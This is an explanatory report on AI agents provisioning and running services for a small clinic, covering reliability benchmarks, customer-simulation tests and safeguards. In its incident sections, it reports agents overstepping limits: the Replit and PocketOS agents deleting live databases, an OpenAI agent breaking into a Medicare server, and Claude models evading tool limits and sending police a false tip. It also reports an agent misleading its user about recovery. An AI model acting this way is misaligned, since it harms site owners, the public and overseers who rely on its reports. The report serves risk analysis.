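FDE-Bench uses no real accounts or credentials, and nobody has to pay for the host, but the clinic can't deploy its service that way. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and programs, says an agent needs an account, a way to pay, and an API token from a host. The token is a credential that lets software give the host instructions. People have usually set these up in a browser by filling in forms, typing card numbers and copying tokens.

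On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare announced a protocol that lets agents do most of this. It designed the protocol with the payment company Stripe, whose service Stripe Projects was the first to use it. The protocol has three parts:

1. Discovery. The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services, such as hosting, databases and web addresses, and chooses what the job needs.
2. Authorisation. The user has already signed in to Stripe, and Stripe vouches for that person's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and sends back a credential. If it has one, the user must approve the agent's access to it.
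3. Payment. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which stands in for the card. Cloudflare can charge the user with it, and the agent never sees the card number.

In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent starts with no Cloudflare account and ends with an application running at a newly bought web address. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

According to Stripe's current documentation, the $100 limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that uses three providers can spend $300. If the clinic wants to spend no more than $100 in total on hosting, a database and text messages, somebody has to divide that amount, perhaps into $20, $20 and $60, and set each provider's limit by hand.

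### What the clinic's manager still does

For a first deployment by this route, a person has to:

- sign in to Stripe, usually in a browser
- add a payment method, if the account has none
- accept the host's terms
- approve the agent's access to any account that already exists

This might take ten minutes, and most of it happens only once. Accepting the terms may take less time. Cloudflare says that people must accept its terms of service, but Stripe's command-line tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without a confirmation prompt. An agent can use that option, so the clinic might agree to terms that nobody there has read, though this also happens without agents.

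The service's credentials must also be copied to the live host, a step that is easy to overlook. Stripe Projects writes them only to a file on the machine where the agent works, and Stripe's documentation leaves the copying to the user. An agent can probably do it with the host's own tools, but if it doesn't, the service will work in every test on the agent's machine and then go live without its database password. The missing address in Vibe Code Bench was a similar mistake.

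The person also takes on the risk. Under the terms that Stripe (2026) published in March for Stripe Projects, the user must be an adult who can enter into a contract. The agent's purchases are legally binding on that user, even if the user never authorised them or they were caused by "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is a technical error by Stripe.

### Changes since April

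Stripe has since added controls. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, announced in June that users could set a different spending limit for each provider. They could also keep separate credentials for development and production, with agents working in development by default. The catalogue had 49 providers then and has more than 60 now. Banna wrote that agents could write code on their own but that setting up accounts, credentials and infrastructure was still too hard for them. Stripe sells a product meant to solve this problem, but the claim is plausible, because better coding would not get an agent past a form that asks for a card.

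On 19 June, Cloudflare went further and let agents deploy without first having an account. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe what happens when an agent tries to deploy with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, without signing in. Wrangler displays a message about the "--temporary" option. When the agent runs the command again with that option, Cloudflare creates an account, puts the program online and returns two links, one to the program and one for claiming the account. Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody claims it within 60 minutes.

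The message matters because a model trained before June couldn't have known about the option. In a post also titled *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes having GPT-5.5 build a small tool that follows web redirects, and reports that the temporary deployment worked as advertised.

Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) lists a database among the supported products, so the clinic's agent could put a fairly complete draft online. The manager could open it on a phone, try a few bookings, and claim the account if everything looked right. But a service that sends reminders two days ahead can't run on an account that lasts an hour. Cloudflare directs production use to permanent accounts, which still require signing in, accepting the terms and providing a card.

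Other companies are working on the same problem. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, wrote an open protocol called auth.md that any website can use to let agents register. Either the company that runs the agent vouches for its user, or the user confirms a one-time code, so both methods tie the agent to a user. Adoption may take a while. Cloudflare helped launch the protocol in May, but in the *auth.md* file it publishes for visiting agents, it tells them not to register that way yet.

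Cloudflare also plans to let agents spend money and identify themselves. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, published in August, describes wallets that would hold stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. The owner would set an allowance, a maximum payment and a list of approved sellers. An agent could then pay a few cents for a single request without opening an account with the seller. The clinic's agent might use this to compare several services that check whether a phone number is still in use. It could also choose to identify itself under its owner's name.

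At the launch, owners could only reserve a name. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) adds that the controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. Ten purchases can each follow the rules but together amount to something the owner would never have approved, though the allowance would cap the cost. The tools for sellers are slightly further along. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 30 September that a system for charging agents was in a closed test with eligible US businesses.

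### Whose account it is

The clinic also needs a payment account for taking deposits and a phone number for sending bulk texts. An agent can fill in the forms if somebody gives it the answers, and Stripe's catalogue includes Twilio, which sends text messages. But the payment and texting accounts have to belong to a person or business, so an agent can't own them.

It also matters who signs in at the start, because under Stripe's terms the user is the customer of every provider the agent signs up with. If the clinic hires a contractor who uses his own Stripe login, the hosting, the patient database and the web address will all be in his name. The service will run just as well, so the clinic may not find out until he stops paying for it.

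## Running it: repeated use, side effects and damage

Suppose the clinic's service is live and sends 200 messages a day, each with a 99.5% chance of being right. On average, one message a day will be wrong, or about 365 a year, even though a score of 99.5% would lead almost any benchmark. Some of the wrong messages will tell patients to come in on the wrong day, and others will say that the clinic is keeping a deposit it should return.

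If one wrong message doesn't make another any more or less likely, the chance of a day without an error is 0.995^200, or about 37%. For 99 days in 100 to be error-free, only about one message in 20,000 could be wrong.

Testing before release reveals little about errors this rare. A tester who sends 100 messages through the service has a 61% chance of seeing no errors. To be 95% sure that fewer than one message in 200 goes wrong, the tester would need about 600 correct messages in a row.

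### When errors are not independent

Software errors often come in groups, so the same average can describe very different services. Suppose a fault in the server's clock makes all 200 of the clinic's daily messages wrong on one day in 200, and every other day is perfect. The average is still one error a day, but the clinic has no errors on 99.5% of days and constant phone calls on the day the clock fails.

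The errors may also fall on the same people. If the service always misreads replies from families who share a phone, one family may get a wrong message every time while nobody else is affected. That is hard on the family but fairly easy to fix, because a programmer can reproduce the error by sending the same reply again. If a model misreads an ordinary reply only once in 200 attempts, the error is harder to track down because it probably won't recur while somebody is investigating.

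Independence matters for double-checking too. If two models read every reply and each independently got one in 200 wrong, both would be wrong on one reply in 40,000, or about once in 200 days at 200 replies a day. But if both models find the same replies confusing, the second will catch much less of what the first gets wrong.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where somebody can pick out a good result and discard the rest, such as writing a function that already has reliable tests. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for jobs like customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61%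 of the benchmark's shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

To estimate either measure for a task, researchers run the task n times, count c successes and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so here it counts the possible groups of k attempts among the n recorded. The formula for pass^k gives the share of these groups that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures.

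Suppose an agent reschedules an appointment correctly in 18 of 20 trials, and k is 4. Only two trials failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. There are 4,845 ways to choose four trials from the 20, and 3,060 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 0.63. In more than a third of the groups, the agent fails at least once.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.9^4, or 0.66, is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average, especially with few trials. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two trials, it will pass both a quarter of the time, one half the time and neither a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in those three cases, for a weighted average of 0.375, while the formula gives 1, 0 and 0, for the correct average of 0.25.

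A benchmark's pass^k is the chance that an agent completes a task on all k attempts, averaged over the tasks, so it depends on how the agent's failures are spread among them. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks has a pass^20 of about 12%, while an agent that always completes nine and never completes the tenth has a pass^20 of 90%. Both score 90% on a single attempt, but a clinic would usually be better off with the second agent, because the staff can find out which job it can't do and do that one themselves.

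### Looking at the records

Someone has to notice a failure before it can be counted, and an agent's own account of its work is a poor guide. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room away from the elevators. The agent takes the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The guest finds out at check-in. A grader who read only the conversation might pass the agent.

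ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft built with the data company Toloka, checks the side effects instead. It has 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations: a shop, a car insurer, a travel company, an online bank and a consulting firm. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the preference and the support ticket must show the right resolution. The agent can take any route to that result, but the software compares the whole database with the expected one, so an extra change also counts as a failure. A language model judges only what the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent warned the guest that it couldn't guarantee a quiet room.

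Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. These three show how different the measures can be:

| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | At least one of 20 (pass@20) | All 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks. If it had had the same 65.36% chance on every task, it would have done so on fewer than one task in a thousand. It failed every attempt on 45 tasks, and on the remaining 334 it passed about 61% of attempts. Those 334 are the awkward ones for an owner, because a demonstration may well go smoothly even though the system will sometimes fail the same task later.

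Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 look equally good when each task is tried once. Kimi can do more of the tasks if somebody checks the results and asks again, but when nobody is checking, Claude is the better choice for the tasks it can do.

The example of the empty field is unusual. Averaged across models, only 2.5% of failed runs involved an agent that looked things up but never tried to make the change. In 77.5%, a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent didn't recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change, for example by updating the wrong record or applying the wrong policy. The remaining 7.9% failed because of what the agent told the customer.

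For the clinic, the 12.1% is the most troubling figure. A failed lookup leaves the deposit where it was, and a patient who gets no refund will complain, but a refund to the wrong patient may go unnoticed by both the patient who received it and the one who was owed it. If GPT-5.4's failures followed the average pattern, about 4% of all its attempts would have made a wrong change of this kind.

### Easy questions, asked again

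All the models in Microsoft's test are now well behind the best. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 current models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of the same problem, with different names, a different order or a different layout. Every model answered each question six times, without tools. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets four out of four attempts right on all four versions, 16 correct answers in total:

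| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, although each got between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the strict score, a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 attempts right earns only a third of the credit for that family, because four attempts chosen at random from the six on the affected question will exclude the one failure only a third of the time.

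Even so, the strict scores are much higher than they would be if errors were independent. With a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, GPT-6.2 Astra would then get all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated on a few questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions that it got right on only some attempts.

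Tests can miss a model's wrong answers because they are often concentrated in one version of a question within a family of similar ones. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had only one version that failed, while the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester at the clinic who sees the right result for "can't make Tuesday" still knows less about how the model will handle "Tuesday's no good". Using a different model as a checker wouldn't fully solve this, because the models often failed on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, though they rarely missed the other three.

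The scores don't transfer directly to the clinic. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Visual mistakes caused about 73% of the wrong answers, but the clinic's service mostly reads text. The human testers got 90.8% of the original versions right, below the best models' single-try scores.

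More reasoning made the models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35.3% on the strict score with low effort and 67.6% with its highest effort. Almost every model could already solve at least one version in each family at low effort, so the extra reasoning mainly helped models repeat what they could already do. The gains were larger on text and arithmetic than on pictures. The clinic could therefore make its system somewhat more reliable by paying for more tokens, but replies would be slower.

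### What a second attempt can't undo

ThinkingBox starts every run with fresh records and discards whatever the agent did. The clinic can't do that, and whether it can correct a mistake depends on where the side effect occurred.

If the service moves an appointment to the wrong day in the clinic's calendar, reception can move it back. If it deletes a patient's record, somebody can restore it if a copy exists. If it refunds the wrong person, the clinic can ask for the money back but may not get it. Nobody can take back a text message. The clinic can send a correction, but if the first message told a daughter about an appointment her mother was keeping private, a second will only draw attention to it.

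Retrying a request that seems to have failed can repeat an action that already went through. Suppose the service sends the payment company a request for a £20 deposit. The company takes the money, but its confirmation gets lost. The service's request times out, so it tries again, and the patient pays twice. The simulated airline in Sierra's benchmark had the same fault, with bookings that went through despite an error message.

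The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the service creates for each payment it intends to make and sends with every attempt. When the payment company receives the same reference again, it returns the result of the first attempt and takes no more money. An agent that writes each request afresh may create a new reference each time, which could allow duplicate payments, so it's safer to have ordinary code create the reference once.

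### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. About nine days in, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but that instruction was only text in the conversation. The agent could still run commands on the live data because Replit then used one database for both development and the live application.

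Lemkin found out within about a day. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

The second case dates from April 2026 and involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jer Crane, who runs the company, says a Cursor coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, with a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion.

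The deletion took about nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the backups were lost too. The newest separate copy was three months old. Crane's team noticed almost at once and worked to reconstruct customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails until Railway recovered the data a couple of days later. Railway has since added a delay to that kind of deletion.

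Both stories come mainly from the owners, and neither shows how often this happens. Agents presumably do a lot of work on live systems without deleting anything, and people have long been deleting production databases by hand. Each agent had a working way to delete live data, and only an instruction or an assumption was meant to stop it, so it seems clear that neither needed to break through a protection.

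### A research task and a Medicare server

It can take months for anyone to find out that an agent has acted on somebody else's computer, whereas an owner who loses a database notices quickly.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to describe what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

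The agent had no account on the site, but it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page for requesting reports. According to OpenAI, it read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or credentials, or deleted anything. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

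OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff began checking the report and strengthening the system on 14 September, and confirmed the flaw the next day, 88 days after the agent used it.

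The flaw was the agency's, and anyone on the internet could have found it. But the task was desk research, and whoever set it probably never considered that the agent might attack a server, just as they would not have warned a human researcher against doing so.

### Forms on other people's websites

Anthropic reviewed its own records in a similar way. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool.

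Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the intrusions during security tests that it covered in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It describes most of them as persistence, in which a model that can't finish its task works around the obstacle when it should stop. Some involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic has notified all of those agencies.

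Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts the company reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a rate, and "minimal" is Anthropic's own judgement. A review that began in July uncovered most of the cases. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic.

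The form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant parts of Anthropic's report. The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

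On 18 July the model filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember somebody matching the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. There was no damage to repair, but only because a spam filter happened to stop the tip. If it had got through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or called the victim's family.

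The instruction about destructive submissions probably meant that the model shouldn't break or delete anything, as most programmers would understand it. A false witness statement does neither. The text in the form was harmless as data and could do damage only because of who was going to read it.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works. It also said it was changing how it trains the models, to make such behaviour less likely.

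### What the usual safeguards would have done

Long before AI, people who ran live systems had ways to limit the damage from mistakes. This is how four of them would have worked in these cases:

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Medicare site | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | No help, since the agent used no credential | No help, since anyone could use the form |
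| Test copy | Prevents it, if kept apart from live data | Already in use, but the agent found a way out | Prevents it, but restricts the research to saved pages | Prevents it |
| Backups | Made the repair possible | Went with the data they were protecting | No help | No help |
| Approval for risky steps | Prevents it, if software enforces it | Prevents it | Prevents it, if somebody understands the request | Prevents it, if it covers forms |

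A narrow credential allows only what the job requires. The clinic's service needs to read the calendar and return deposits, so its payment credential should not let it send money anywhere else. The agent that maintains the code shouldn't have that credential at all. Setting this up takes an hour or two, and each new feature may then need another permission from someone who can grant it. After several requests, that person will be tempted to hand over a credential that allows everything. Some providers don't offer narrow credentials, as Crane discovered.

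A test copy needs its own host and its own data. Real patient records shouldn't go into it, but invented patients tend to have one phone each and correctly spelled names, so tests on the copy will miss some of the faults that matter. The copy also has to be isolated from the live system. PocketOS had a test copy, but it didn't protect the live system once the agent had a token that worked on everything.

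Backups protect against deletion, but they can't restore anything added since the last copy. If the clinic copies its database each night and an agent deletes the original at four in the afternoon, that day's new bookings are lost. The payment company still has the day's deposits, and somebody has to match each one to a patient. The backups should be kept under a separate account, with a credential that no agent holds. Somebody should also practise restoring one every few months, so that the first attempt isn't during an emergency. Storage is cheap, and the practice takes a few hours a year.

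Another common safeguard is staged release, which gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. It wouldn't have helped in any of the four cases, because none of them began with a new version, but it would help the clinic with ordinary updates. Suppose the new version handles 5% of messages, or ten a day. If it gets every message wrong, the clinic will know on the first day, and ten patients will have been confused instead of 200. If it gets one in ten wrong, there is a 65% chance of at least one error on the first day. If it gets one in 200 wrong, the first error would take 20 days on average to occur, and somebody would still have to notice it. Both versions have to keep running during the trial.

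Approval means that the software pauses before a risky step until a person agrees. The harness or the host's system must enforce the pause, because the software may not follow a written instruction to wait, as Lemkin's case shows. The time this takes depends on how many steps need approval. If checking a message takes 20 seconds, 200 messages take more than an hour a day, and a receptionist who has approved 199 good ones isn't likely to read the last one closely. It makes more sense to ask only about large refunds, deletions and anything the service hasn't done before. The request also has to make clear what will happen. A tired programmer at PocketOS might have approved "Delete volume?" but probably not "Delete the live database and all its backups?"

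Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect ones) that monitors for models that try to break out of a test or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This takes much less human attention than approving every action, but a classifier also makes mistakes, and if it blocks a legitimate reminder, the patient won't receive it.

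The easiest precaution is often to make an irreversible step reversible for a while. The service can mark a record as deleted but keep it for 30 days. It can hold a batch of reminders for ten minutes, so that someone who sees 200 identical messages in the queue has time to stop them. That delay doesn't matter for reminders that go out two days ahead. But a patient who writes in about chest pain needs an immediate reply, so the clinic has to exempt such messages from the delay and send them straight to a person. A limit on messages per hour, like the monthly spending limits on an agent's accounts, caps the damage without anybody having to foresee the cause.

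## Programs that have to deal with people

Suppose a patient texts the clinic an hour before her appointment: "son's been sick all night, can't come, and I'm not losing £20 over it". To answer her well, the service needs some knowledge of people, which divides roughly into four abilities:

- Working out what a person wants. She may want another day, a refund or just some sympathy, and she hasn't asked for any of them.
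- Keeping to the rules when the person pushes back. If the clinic keeps deposits after late cancellations, the service has to tell her so, even if she replies that reception always lets her off.
- Guiding someone through steps only they can take. To book again, she has to open a payment page on her own phone, which the service can't see.
- Predicting how someone will take a message. "Your deposit has been forfeited" may be correct and still lose the clinic a patient.

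An agent that interviews a client needs these abilities too, but the client has a reason to be patient with it because they want the software to work, while a parent with a sick child has no such reason.

### A customer with a hidden goal

Sierra's τ-bench measures all of these except the ability to predict how someone will take a message. In the original version, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customers of a shop and an airline. Each simulated customer had instructions that the agent being tested could not see. The agent had a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records.

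In one case, a model plays a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. The model's instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, but to ask how much she would save either way. They also include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent has to find out what she wants, explain the rule and process only the return.

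The agent passes if the final database is correct and the customer has received the right information, as in Sierra's later test of builders. For Davis, that information is the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent can use any wording in its replies.

The airline tasks focus more on refusing requests. In one, a customer wants to change a flight to a different city. The policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel. The booking software enforces some of the rules itself. Others, such as how many bags a customer can check for free, exist only in the policy, and the agent could break them without getting an error.

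The scoring misses some mistakes. An agent that processed Davis's return before she agreed to it would pass, although the policy requires her confirmation. And when the right response is just to refuse, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent could match it by doing nothing.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in 2024, but only about 35% of the airline tasks. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the shop tasks with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a list of published scores. On the airline tasks of the 2025 version, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* with 80.0% on 20 November 2026.

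Both leaders are older models, so the best scores possible today are probably higher. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies that host models, runs the test to compare those companies rather than the models. Sierra has corrected some of the tasks and simulated customers since 2024, so part of the rise may come from a fairer test. Even so, an agent that reads a short policy and deals with a cooperative customer in writing now usually gets the result right.

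### When the customer has to act

The 2025 version, τ²-bench, added a phone company whose customers have to do part of the work. The agent can change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can restart the phone or switch on data roaming. Researchers can run the same tasks in a "solo" mode, in which the agent controls everything.

Sierra's *τ²-bench* post (2025) reports that success fell by up to 25 percentage points when agents had to work through a customer instead of acting alone, even with models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Since the technical problems were the same, most of the drop must come from the difficulty of giving instructions and finding out what happened. The drop may be smaller for current models.

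Real customers might also cause a bigger drop than simulated ones. Sierra tied each simulated customer to a simulated phone, so the customer can't describe a setting that doesn't exist. A real patient on the clinic's payment page may report a button that isn't there, or say "done" after closing the page too early, so the clinic's service should check with the payment company before it confirms the booking.

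### Voice calls and a shelf of documents

In March 2026, Sierra added voice calls and document search under the name τ³-Bench. The simulated callers have accents and bad connections, and they interrupt. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* post (2026) gives these approximate scores at launch:

| Kind of agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning before each reply | 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | 54% |
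| Voice, clean sound and no interruptions | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic calls | 26–38% |

Most of the gap between the best text agents and the voice agents on realistic calls seems to come from the voice agents' lack of reasoning, because a caller won't wait half a minute for a model to think. Realistic noise lowers scores by roughly a further 5 to 13 points. The voice agents had the most trouble identifying the caller. If the agent mishears one letter of an email address, it can't find the account, and everything after that fails. The clinic has elderly patients who would rather phone than text, so it should be cautious about replacing its receptionist with a voice agent.

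The document tasks take place at a bank. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), an agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policy. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents, so it can't act until it has read them. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces the original results in a table. GPT-5.2 scored highest when agents searched for themselves, at 25.5%. When the researchers gave agents exactly the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 39.7%.

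Even with perfect search, agents would therefore have failed about 60% of the tasks. Disputing a card payment can require an agent to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit in the right order, and the agent fails the task if it gets one step wrong. Newer models probably score higher.

### Are simulated customers too easy?

One objection to all these results is that a language model playing a customer is easier to serve than a real one. To test this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

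A possible reason is that people and simulated customers wrote differently in the transcripts. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they tried another approach where a person might complain. The simulations are therefore probably weakest at testing whether an agent follows the rules under pressure, because the simulated customers apply so little.

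Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less uniform difference. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, set by how often GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 39% of the time on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, and 30.8% of the time on those where it had always failed.

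Some of that second result was bound to happen, because a task that an agent failed five times out of five can only look easier on a new trial. The drop on the moderate tasks is harder to explain by chance, though it is based on only three tasks.

The agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. With people who speak Standard American English, it was 50.6%. With people who speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, it was 39.4%. Among speakers over 55, the rates were 52.1% for Standard American English and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A clinic that tested its service on simulated patients could estimate the average success rate about right for some of its patients and badly overestimate it for others.

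The people in both studies were also acting from a script, with nothing at stake. A real patient may be in pain or short of money, so even the lower figures could be too high.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said yes after 71% of the conversations that the software marked as failures and 67% of those it marked as passes. Neither judgement is always right. A customer can't see that a record is wrong, and someone whose request the agent correctly refused may call that a failure. But the clinic evidently can't rely on a high τ-bench score to predict whether its patients will be satisfied.

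### How people take a message

Most of people's reactions leave no record, so it is hard to measure whether a model can predict them. Researchers can, however, count clicks in experiments on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a secret. Criminal use is a separate subject, and the click rate matters here only as a measure of social skill.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received a fully automated message, 54% clicked, the same rate as for messages by human experts. The rate was 56% for automated messages that a person had checked and 12% for a control message. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

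Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie with the experts is weak evidence that the model was as good as they were. Either true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the model wrote a separate one for each person. The gap between 54% and 12% is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A much bigger experiment found that phishing messages personalised by humans still worked better than those personalised by models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 people at a university. The click rate was 24.2% for human-personalised messages, 10.0% for model-personalised messages and about 4% for generic ones. Only 99 people received the human-personalised messages, but the difference is statistically clear.

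The researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card, so stronger ones might have come closer to matching the humans. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the institute behind the study, says all the participants had received security training. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click. That would help explain why even the human messages did so much better in the earlier study.

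Two other studies asked people for their opinions of messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), people rated AI-written messages as less suspicious than real phishing messages. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults judged AI-written messages in a survey, and the share who said they would click rose from 31.9% for the least personal messages to 43.0% for the most personal.

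What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do. Francia and colleagues' participants knew that every message was fake, which might have made them more suspicious than usual. But they also had to read each one and choose a response, while people at work may never open it. These effects work in opposite directions, so no simple adjustment can correct the figures. The comparison between more and less personal messages is more useful, because everybody judged both under the same conditions. Details that didn't match the participants' jobs made the messages less convincing, so a model also needs facts about the particular person.

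Even observed clicks measure a narrow skill. A deceptive message can succeed for its sender even if 90% of people ignore it, but a reminder would fail badly if it annoyed 90% of the clinic's patients. The clinic also needs to predict rare bad reactions, which click rates don't measure.

### A shop whose customers wanted discounts

AI agents that run real shops face pressure from customers that simulated customers don't apply. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people filled the fridge.

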